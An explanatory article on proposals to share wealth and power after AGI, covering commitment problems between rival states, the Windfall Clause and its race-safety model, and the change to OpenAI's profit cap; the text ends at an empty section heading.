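# Advance agreements to share wealth and resources after AGI

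## What is being divided, and why agree before AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Nobody yet knows which company or country will control such systems, or how much they will yield. In an advance agreement, a company, government or individual promises, before this is known, to hand over part of whatever it later gains. Proposals range from sharing a single company's profits to settling who owns the solar system.

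### What there is to divide

Money is the simplest case. A company whose AI did much of the world's work could earn unprecedented profits, and it could promise in advance to share part of them with the public.

Ownership of the company is a bigger prize. Today a person without property can still sell their labour. If machines do nearly all the work, most income will go to the owners of capital and land, and anyone who starts with nothing will find it very hard to work their way up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that capital and land are distributed far less equally than earnings.

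Control of the AI systems is separate from wealth. Whoever instructs the systems may no longer need anyone else's cooperation. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who might desert, but an automated army and bureaucracy would remove that dependence. A household that received a generous yearly dividend but had no say over the systems would keep the dividend only as long as the people controlling them chose to pay it.

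An agreement could also divide cosmic resources, meaning the energy and matter of the solar system and of the stars and galaxies that probes from Earth could reach. The Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as falls on the Earth. A country that seized even a little of this first could outgrow all others without using force. Forethought also thinks that settlers could defend a star system more easily than attackers could take it. If so, the first division of the stars might last indefinitely, which would be an extreme case of lock-in, where an arrangement becomes very hard to reverse.

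### How one party could end up with nearly everything

Writers on AGI fear that it might not spread as ordinary technologies do, and that its developers could come to rule others, as inventors rarely have. Their concern is a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise very quickly. In March 2025 Forethought estimated that the number of AI systems at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year, because running them was becoming about ten times more efficient annually and the stock of chips was growing two and a half times. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Forethought argued that once AI systems match human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen in a decade.

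In such a period, a lead of a few months might be worth as much as a lead of decades is now. At the extreme, it would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one party to take control over all others if it chooses. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes three ways a country could get there: by outgrowing the rest of the world, by inventing new weapons, or by disabling its rivals' ability to answer a nuclear attack. The essay puts the chance of gaining such an advantage above one half for a country that alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This is a guess that nobody has a good way to check. The case for early deals holds even if the chance is lower, as long as several parties take the prospect seriously and none is sure of winning.

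### The case for signing early

Suppose five rivals each have a 20% chance of controlling everything after AGI and an 80% chance of getting nothing. They could instead agree to take a fifth each. Each rival's average share is the same either way, but most governments would surely prefer the guaranteed fifth. A fifth of an enormously larger economy is enough to keep a country safe and make its people rich, and the other four fifths would buy things that matter less. Forethought argues that the United States and China should each value a guaranteed 20% of future power above a 20% chance of all of it.

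Once somebody has won, they no longer have a reason to share, because keeping the promise would mean giving up four fifths of everything and the losers have nothing left to offer in return. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares this to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can agree on a policy that benefits both before lightning hits the house, but no insurer will sell that policy afterwards.

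A front-runner can also gain from a deal. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The gain shrinks as the odds become more lopsided, and it disappears for a party that values its last galaxy as highly as its first, because that party values the guaranteed share and the gamble equally.

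The same thing happens inside countries. Almost every American might now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government. As it becomes clearer which people AI could enable to seize it, those people will have both a motive to resist restrictions and more power to do so. But people who sign an agreement before AGI will know less about what they are giving away than if they waited.

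### One power or several

Many advocates of early deals want both a fair split of the money and plural power, meaning that several independent parties keep enough power that none can dictate to the rest.

Their first reason is that a single ruler could impose one set of values on everybody, leaving those who disagree with nowhere to go. Superintelligent advisers might not solve this problem, though Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that a surprising number of its early readers thought a ruler who had them would work out what is good and then do it. If there are objective moral truths, the paper argues, they may strike most people as alien, and a ruler could learn them and remain unmoved. If there are none, two people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to reach the same conclusions. A sole ruler might still govern well, but so much would depend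 on the ruler's initial values that it would be risky to let a race decide who rules.

If there were several powers, citizens could also compare their systems and see which works better, and each power would have some reason to improve.

The most unusual argument is that people with different values can trade. If a majority wants a good life of a familiar kind and a minority wants as much happiness in the universe as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Each would get nearly everything it hoped for. A single ruler would have no one to make such a bargain with. Forethought acknowledges that the argument is weaker when two groups both want every galaxy for incompatible purposes, because they have little to trade.

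The opposing worry is that parties who can bargain can also extort. Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals on a huge scale unless Bob pays. Callous groups have an advantage here, because a group that values many lives cannot convincingly threaten to destroy them. If suffering takes few resources to produce and is hard to make up for, even a few threats carried out might do more harm than all the trade did good. Forethought has not studied the subject in depth, and is unsure whether the parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or whether it would last.

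Rivals may also waste much of what they have. A country that cuts corners on safety can overtake a more careful one, which pushes the careful one to cut corners too. A world with a thousand times today's industry could also build a thousand times as many nuclear warheads.

These objections seem strongest against dividing power among several parties without rules for how they use it. A treaty that divided the galaxies but left everyone free to blackmail each other would be a bad deal. But rules, like shares, depend on the parties keeping their promise to respect them.

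### Why the stronger party's promise is hard to believe

The standard account of this difficulty comes from the study of war. War destroys things, so for any war there should be some settlement that leaves both sides better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives two main reasons why the sides don't always find it. One is that each side hides its strength or bluffs about its resolve. The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal that all sides want today fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it.

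Fearon begins with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because a man who has been killed cannot retaliate. Similarly, if one party to a treaty gains a decisive strategic advantage, the others can't retaliate if it breaks the treaty.

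The problem takes another form when power is about to shift. Suppose two countries, A and B, divide an income of 100 in each of two years. A is building AGI, but B is stronger for now. A war would cost each side 10, and the winner would keep all the income from then on. B would have a 70% chance of winning a war in the first year. Fighting then is therefore worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to B and 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to A. Both can do better by agreeing that B takes 70 a year and A takes 30, which gives B 140 and A 60 over the two years.

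In the second year, A has its AGI and would win a war nine times in ten. B can then expect 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from fighting, so A can demand almost all the income and B will accept. B foresees this in the first year. Even if A hands over the entire 100 that year, B's total comes to about 100, whereas attacking at once is worth 130. So B attacks, even though both countries preferred the deal and A may have intended to keep it.

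Fearon's own model runs over an unlimited number of periods. Write p₁ for A's chance of winning a war now, p₂ for its higher chance from the next period on, c for the cost of war to B, and δ for the weight, between 0 and 1, that both sides give to the next period relative to this one. B does better to attack immediately whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

In this model, B fears the peace terms it would have to accept, not a later attack. Neither side misreads the other or is especially greedy.

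Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a single mechanism behind several kinds of conflict, including coups, civil wars and wars between states. Bargaining breaks down when the amount one side can secure by force rises by more than both sides together save by not fighting. In the example, the amount A can secure by force rises by 30, from 50 to 80, while peace saves only 20. Large, rapid shifts in power make promises fail, and an intelligence explosion would be about as large and rapid as a shift in power can get.

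The cost of war makes fighting less likely. If war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, Powell's version of the model implies that very patient states fight only when A's chance of winning rises by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a third, the rise must exceed 50 percentage points, and if it destroys half or more, no rise is large enough. This is somewhat reassuring where both sides have nuclear weapons. But it doesn't make A's promise more credible, because B keeps the peace and later accepts whatever A chooses to leave it.

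Europe before 1914 is a partial example. Russia was growing stronger, and Austria and Germany feared what it would do in the Balkans. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claims only that this inability to make a binding deal made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it alone caused the First World War.

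Recent papers disagree about how far this logic applies to AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that states would go to war over a nuclear-armed rival's computing projects, partly because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but adds that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) holds that no realistic commitment between states can change their incentives once they believe their survival is at stake. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is more hopeful about an American promise not to trample other countries. It concedes that rivals who felt certain of the danger would be hard to convince, but it expects most rivals to be unsure, in which case a modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. These last two papers disagree less than they seem to, since both doubt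 that promises would work on a rival convinced of the danger. Reassuring a nervous rival for a few years is also much easier than making the eventual winner share what it gains.

Uncertainty about who will win gives every party a reason to sign an early deal, but whoever wins will still have a reason to break it. Technical devices that bind a party to its word might help, though *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make believable commitments is "dual-use", since a party could also use it to make its threats believable.

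Any proposal has to answer four questions. The first is who is making the promise, since a company's directors can change and one legislature usually cannot bind the next. The second is what they promise, which could be money, shares, a say over the AI systems, or territory in space. A payment alone does not change who has control. The third is what event triggers the payment and who decides that it has happened. If the terms are vague, the richest party will interpret them. The fourth is who could enforce the promise once the promiser is stronger than everyone else, since a court can compel a company only while the state behind the court is stronger than the company.

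## The Windfall Clause: a company promises part of its extreme profits

A windfall clause is a contract in which a company agrees to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. It is fairly clear about who promises what and when payment is due, but much less clear about who could make the company pay.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He proposed a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ideals. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to the book, he too favoured agreeing before anyone knows who will benefit most, though he saw that it is hard to interest people in a project before it looks important.

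Bostrom wrote that a company could follow the principle by paying its shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and sharing everything above it equally among all people. Countries could do the same if their output exceeded, say, 90% of the world's. He thought such a promise would cost almost nothing to make, because any given company was very unlikely to reach the ceiling.

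Six years later, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out in *The Windfall Clause* what the contract might contain. The company would sign it with a "distributor", an organisation that would receive the money and spend it for the public good. They replaced Bostrom's fixed ceiling with a share of gross world product, the yearly output of the world economy, because a trillion dollars might be an unremarkable profit in a much richer world. They defined a windfall as a profit so large by this measure that only transformative AI could produce it, and used 1% of gross world product as a rough threshold.

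### What a company would owe

The payments work like a progressive income tax. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so a company that earns more always keeps more. The report's rates are illustrative, and a better schedule is expected to replace them.

The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year. Suppose a company that has signed the clause earns $3 trillion in a year before income tax, equal to 2.5% of world output.

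| Profit as a share of gross world product | Part of the $3 trillion in this bracket | Rate | Amount due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $1.08 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.8 trillion | 20% | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
| Total | $3 trillion | | $370.8 billion |

The company gives away about 12% of its profit and keeps more than $2.6 trillion before tax. The donation would be far larger than any in the history of philanthropy, but it comes to only about $45 each if divided equally among everyone alive. If it all went to the poorest tenth of humanity, they would get about $450 each. That would matter a great deal to them, but the donation would not replace the wages of everyone who had lost a job to AI.

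The 1% bracket is mainly meant to let the company and the distributor practice the arrangement while the sums are small. The rate roughly matches what large American companies already give to charity. A company that had paid for several years would also struggle to argue in court that it never meant to be bound by the contract. In 2018, only Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, earned enough to fall into this bracket. Apple fell short, with profits of about 0.06% of gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket.

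"The Windfall Clause" left open who should get the money and sketched three kinds of distributor. One is a panel of experts who would fund whatever improved welfare most per dollar, but could not approve grants that mainly benefit their own country. Another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third would fund teams that use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. None of these would give the public any control over the AI itself, and even if the company paid in shares, the shares would carry no votes.

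### Why signing looked cheap

A company that signs benefits straight away. It may recruit idealistic researchers more easily, and governments may be less inclined to seize or heavily tax a business that has already promised to share. The report cites a Belgian mining company, Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which made so much from uranium for the atomic bomb that it feared nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government of the Congo a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had earned.

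The costs, by contrast, are distant and unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in a world economy of $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, which they assumed for simplicity would continue forever. After discounting at 10% a year and allowing for the 1% probability, they put the present cost at about $649 million. That is roughly 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year.

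The cost is this low mainly because the payments are 41 years away and the company is unlikely ever to owe them. If they began in ten years and the company had a one-in-ten chance of earning enough to owe them, the same method would give a cost of about $170 billion. Whatever the odds, a company that signs gives up nearly a tenth of the value of its chance at such profits, which is a serious cost if investors value the company mainly for that chance.

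The report recognises that time is short, because a company whose managers look after their shareholders should be less willing to sign the nearer it gets to a windfall. The companies with the best prospects are therefore the least likely to make the promise.

### What American law would allow

Directors have a duty to act in the company's interest, so a shareholder might object to their giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. Delaware law matters most because so many large American companies are incorporated there. Its courts generally defer to directors' judgment and accept that charity can benefit a company through goodwill. They also expect gifts to be reasonable, and use as a guide the federal tax rule that lets companies deduct donations of up to 10% of taxable income. In the one Delaware case that O'Keefe and colleagues found on this point, the court approved a museum gift that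 one side valued at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%.

The payment in the example above would exceed 10%. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare the promise to stock options. In 2005, the year it was valued at $100 million, Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a small company, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

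This argument seems good for a company whose prospect of windfall profits is remote, but it is weaker for one that expects AGI within a few years. The report accepts that signing could breach the directors' duty if windfall profits were imminent.

Under Delaware precedent, shareholders would also probably have only three years from the signing to object, and later payments would not restart that period. After that, a court would be reluctant to cancel the contract because doing so would hurt a distributor that had done nothing wrong.

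If the company refused to pay, the distributor could sue. If the distributor has promised something in return, such as publicising the gifts, the clause is an ordinary contract. Even without such a promise, American courts often enforce promises to charities. Courts in California and New York require evidence that somebody acted on the promise, but O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up a distributor would be enough.

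Everyone else would depend largely on the distributor's willingness to sue the company. The parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, so a distributor run by the company's friends could quietly release the company from its promise. One safeguard in the report is to give an outsider a contractual right to sue the managers of its proposed grant-making fund if they neglect their mission. A clause could give someone a similar right to sue the company itself.

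### Ways to avoid paying

With so much money at stake, a company's lawyers would look hard for loopholes. The most obvious is to book the profits in another company within the same group. A well-drafted clause can prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. The company also could not lawfully avoid payment by giving the money to shareholders first, because a binding clause would create a debt, and a company may only pay dividends out of what is left after its debts.

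The company might instead sell its AI systems to one that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit, so the seller would owe a share of it. This works for a sale at full value, but less well if the company splits in two and gives its shareholders stock in the new company, because then there is no sale price to share. The contract would have to bind any successor that took over the technology.

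Reinvestment is harder to deal with. Spending on research lowers reported profit at once, and spending on data centres lowers it over the years in which the company writes them off. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might have good reasons to reinvest every dollar in growth, and it could become the most powerful organisation on Earth without reporting a windfall. The report recommends that companies be able to reinvest prudently without penalty, but leaves the accounting rules for later. Tying payments to the company's market value would avoid the problem, since managers cannot easily depress the share price without angering shareholders. However, the company might then owe money in a year when it had made no profit.

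A signatory could also lobby for a tax that would release it from the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a fair, global tax on windfalls should replace the clause, so that companies don't pay twice, but that a badly designed national tax should not. They would have an independent body decide whether a tax qualified. That body would come under great pressure, because a company facing a 20% charge would gain from persuading a friendly government to pass a 5% tax and then claiming that it had already paid. Governments could also tax windfalls without any clause. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a later proposal, would let them add a tax bracket, such as an extra 10% on incomes above a trillion dollars.

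Another problem is that investors may prefer companies that haven't signed. The report proposes letting the company pay in shares and giving new investors a stronger claim on the windfall than the distributor has. Paying in shares changes little by itself, because a company can sell shares to raise cash or use cash to buy them back. Exempting new investors altogether would protect them, but a start-up that raised money many times could end up with a clause covering only a small fraction of its profits.

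Finally, the company might refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a company with windfall profits would be "one of the most powerful agents in the world", and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. But a company willing to threaten judges would probably also withhold its best legal AI. In the conference version of *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) concede that the clause alone probably cannot solve the problem of deliberate defiance.

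### Whether rivals would join

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the clause mainly to spread wealth. Bova, Müller and Harack argue in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) that it could also make AI development safer by making it less important to win the AI race. They build on a 2016 model of such a race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In that model, each of *n* firms has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If there is a disaster, every firm gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. The variable *e*, called enmity, measures how much a firm minds losing to a rival.

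Suppose the firms know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore raise its safety only until these two are equal, which happens at

*s* = Δ/*e*.

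If the lead (Δ) is larger than the enmity (*e*), the leader can choose full safety. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Now add a clause under which the winner gives away a share τ of its prize. Firms put some value on the causes that receive the money, though less than on keeping it. Write *d* for that shortfall, so that a firm values a donated dollar at 1 − *d* of a dollar it wins. The winner now gets 1 − τ*d* if there is no disaster. A loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *d*), because it too values the donations. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from *e* to (1 − τ)*e*, and the leader's safety rises to

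*s* = Δ(1 − τ*d*) / ((1 − τ)*e*),

again with a maximum of 1. If *d* is 0.3 in the example above, a pledge of 68% is just enough to remove the danger. The leader's expected payoff doubles from 0.4 to about 0.8, and the runner-up's rises from 0.2 to about 0.64. Both give up a large part of a prize that they would probably have destroyed.

Firms may also have to decide whether to sign before they know who is ahead. In the paper's standard case, there are two firms, μ is 2 and *e* is 0.5. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is 23% and each firm's expected payoff is about 0.58. If both pledge everything, neither has a reason to cut corners and each gets 1 − *d*, so both gain by signing if *d* is below about 0.42.

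A more dangerous race makes the clause more attractive, because the firms have less to lose by signing. With five firms instead of two, leads are usually smaller, the chance of disaster rises to 45%, and the expected payoff falls to about 0.33. The firms would then sign for any *d* up to about 0.67. That is above their enmity of 0.5, so they would sign even if they liked the clause's charities less than they liked seeing a rival win. Greater enmity or a lower μ has a similar effect. Bova and colleagues sensibly warn policymakers against making the race more dangerous to get firms to sign.

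These results depend on much larger pledges than the rates in the 2020 report would produce, though Bostrom's version, in which a company gives away everything above the ceiling, could produce pledges that large. In the example with the 60% chance of disaster, a pledge of 12%, about what the $3 trillion company would owe, raises the leader's safety only from 0.40 to 0.44. The results also depend on the winner and the losers valuing the donations equally. If the winner's chief executive chose the charities, the power to direct a fortune would still be a large prize for winning. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this worry, and a commenter there doubts that supervision by the company's board would do much to fix it.

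Bova and colleagues then ask whether firms would back out once they learned one another's capabilities. They conclude that firms would rarely want to, because it is often easier to find an acceptable clause at that stage than before the race. But even if the leader would accept some clause, it might not keep the one it had signed. By the paper's formulas, a leader far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway loses by staying in any clause that costs it something. In the standard case, the leader is that far ahead about 56% of the time. If the firms had pledged everything and *d* were 0.3, the leader would prefer to have no clause about 68% of the time. The clause therefore holds best in a close race, and the firm most likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage has the least reason to stay in it.

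The model assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings, but argue that firms have a strong incentive to find believable ways to commit. That incentive lasts only until the race ends. Once the danger has passed, the winner's safety no longer depends on its promise, so the commitment problem remains.

The model also assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This stops firms from waiting for others to bear the cost, but it also means any one firm can block the agreement. In practice, the signatories would have to include companies in both the United States and China, but the paper leaves cross-border agreements to later research.

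### What companies have done

AABoyles (2020) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, whether a major company would sign by 2025. None did, and none appears to have signed since. OpenAI did cap its investors' returns in 2019, which O'Keefe and colleagues counted as a related idea.

The closest recent promise came from Anthropic in October 2026. The company said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved, according to *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026). Investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, which would make the stake worth around $50 billion. The company said the fund might make larger donations to charities or distribute money to "specific populations", but gave few details.

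Shares have one big advantage over a windfall clause, since they are worth something before any trigger is reached. They also gain value when the company reinvests its profits successfully, whereas reinvestment could leave a windfall clause with nothing to collect. Anthropic said that the stake could increase as the company grows, but a windfall clause would oblige a company to give a larger share as its profits rose. If the stake stayed at 5%, the rates in the 2020 report would collect a larger share of profits than that once the company earned above roughly $1.5 trillion a year, ignoring tax. The fund would also be inside Anthropic. Unless the company gives an outside body the right to enforce the commitment, the public will have no equivalent of the distributor that could sue under a windfall clause.

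The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, began planning a trust to receive windfall money, an idea O'Keefe and colleagues had sketched. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity and might get its first money from windfall clauses. According to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a summary of a talk by Anna Yelizarova, the fund would pay a basic income to the poorest people first, gradually raising the lowest income in the world. In late 2024 the Future of Life Institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

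That nonprofit, also called the Windfall Trust, has since put much of its effort into advising governments. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policies for dealing with job losses and other economic effects of AI, and offers to help countries write their own plans. This is sensible while no company has promised the trust a share of its profits. It also shifts the work from contracts towards public programmes and taxes, which governments can impose on companies that would never volunteer to share their profits.

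## OpenAI's profit cap and what became of it

In 2019 OpenAI, then a company of around 100 employees, made a promise much like a windfall clause. Its investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and a nonprofit with a duty to humanity would own any returns above that. OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025, when it was worth about $500 billion.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Earlier that year Sam Altman, now its chief executive, had suggested to Elon Musk that they structure an AI project so that the technology "belongs to the world", a phrase critics later quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. In tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI said it wanted the benefits of AI to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Its current mission, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", does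 not mention even distribution.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with any careful project with similar values that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter doesn't specify how much anyone would receive, and it leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is careful enough.

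A year later, OpenAI decided it needed billions of dollars for computing and set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and said it expected lower multiples in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019). Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

TechCrunch illustrated the rule with a $10 million investment, whose returns would be capped at $1 billion. If the investment earned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion. If it earned $900 million, the investor would keep all of it.

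OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". With a cap of eight times, for example, the same $10 million investment could return at most $80 million. But The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would exceed 600 times within ten years. OpenAI never published the full list of caps, so the public could not work out how much it stood to receive.

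The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in it, and only those without a stake could vote on payouts to investors. Investors also signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost their entire investment. But OpenAI allowed for changes, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

Unlike the distributor in a windfall clause, the nonprofit owned the company that owed it the excess profits. If its directors agreed to give up the caps, no other recipient could object.

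### How the terms changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit would have run charitable programmes and become a minority shareholder with no special control over the company. Press reports put its future stake at around $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, estimates that stake at between 9% and 19% of the company.

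The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, could have challenged the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove the profit caps but leave the nonprofit in control after all. It completed the change on October 28, 2025, after the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions and agreed not to object.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them now own ordinary shares, whose value is not capped.

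The foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases the further the price is above that level. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers.

The foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them. Two thirds of the shareholders can also vote directors out, but shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in a year. The foundation's control is weakened because nearly the same people sit on both boards. If a director neglected the mission to benefit the company, the foundation board would have to dismiss them, but that board consists largely of the director's colleagues and includes the director.

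Most of the attorneys general's conditions concern control:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model.
- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or merge, and the attorneys general must have 21 days' notice of a change of mission or control.
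- The company must adopt the Charter as its principles and publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.
- Within a year, a second foundation director must leave the company's board or join only the foundation's.

The conditions did not preserve the profit caps, and none of those listed in Not For Private Gain sets a minimum for how much the foundation must give away. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept it off the market if that seemed best for humanity, but that exclusion has been removed.

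### What the foundation gained and gave up

Whether the new terms leave more for the public purpose than the old ones depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The table below compares the two under several assumptions. The company's value is taken to be everything it will ever pay its owners, and is the same under both sets of terms. Under the old terms, the nonprofit receives 2% of payouts, the share the press reported in 2023, until all the other owners have reached their caps, and everything after that. The caps are secret, so the table includes results for two possible totals. Under the new terms, the foundation keeps its 26% undiluted, and the table omits the warrant.

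| Value of OpenAI | Old terms, caps totalling $500 billion | Old terms, caps totalling $2 trillion | New terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $40 billion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new terms are better for the nonprofit until the company's value reaches about 1.35 times the total of the caps. Above that, the old terms quickly become much better, because they would have given the nonprofit every further dollar.

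The warrant cannot close the gap in the bottom row. Even if it gave the foundation all value above $5 trillion (ten times the company's value in October 2025), the other shareholders would still have 74% of the first $5 trillion, or $3.7 trillion. Under the old terms they would have received at most $2 trillion.

However, the annual increase in the caps could reverse the result. If the increase applied to everyone, caps that totalled $500 billion in 2025 would total about $7.7 trillion after 15 years. The nonprofit would then get $2.3 trillion from a $10 trillion company, slightly less than its current 26% stake would give it. The annual increase may therefore have undone much of the promise before the restructuring began.

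The top row of the table also makes the new terms look better than they are, because it assumes the $500 billion is certain. A company can be worth that much because it has a 5% chance of being worth $10 trillion and a 95% chance of failing. In that case, without the annual increase, the old claim would have been worth $400 billion to $475 billion on average, compared with $130 billion for the new stake. The cap was designed for a company with a small chance of enormous success, which is also the case where giving it up loses the most money.

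### Two readings of the deal

Critics say OpenAI rewrote its promise once the promise had become valuable. Not For Private Gain says the public loses from the deal unless the shares and warrant together match the expected value of the old claim, which it describes as unlikely. It also raises the concern that the warrant's deadline gives the foundation a reason to favour speed, since the foundation earns more if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years, even though its own safety committee is supposed to slow the company down when necessary.

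OpenAI argues that the nonprofit's old claim was worth little until the company had already succeeded. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, writes that the foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." The company also needed money, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had made a $22.5 billion investment conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). If investors had refused to buy capped shares, OpenAI might have fallen behind its rivals and never made the extreme profits that the nonprofit had a claim to.

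The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which cites a New York Times report on its tax filing. It has spent little of this so far, giving away about $41 million in 2025. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), it approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million. OpenAI has promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI's risks, but gave no timetable in the announcement.

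OpenAI is probably right that new investors would not accept a cap, but that doesn't fully answer the critics, because it doesn't explain why earlier investors who had already accepted one should be released from it. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and, as The Decoder notes, reportedly had a claim to roughly 49% of profits under the old terms. It ended up with 27% of the company and no cap on its returns. OpenAI could have tried to exempt only new investors. That might have failed, since Microsoft had enough leverage to hold up the whole deal, but if so, the cap was removed because the investors it limited had become too important to refuse.

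### The lawsuit and the planned share offering

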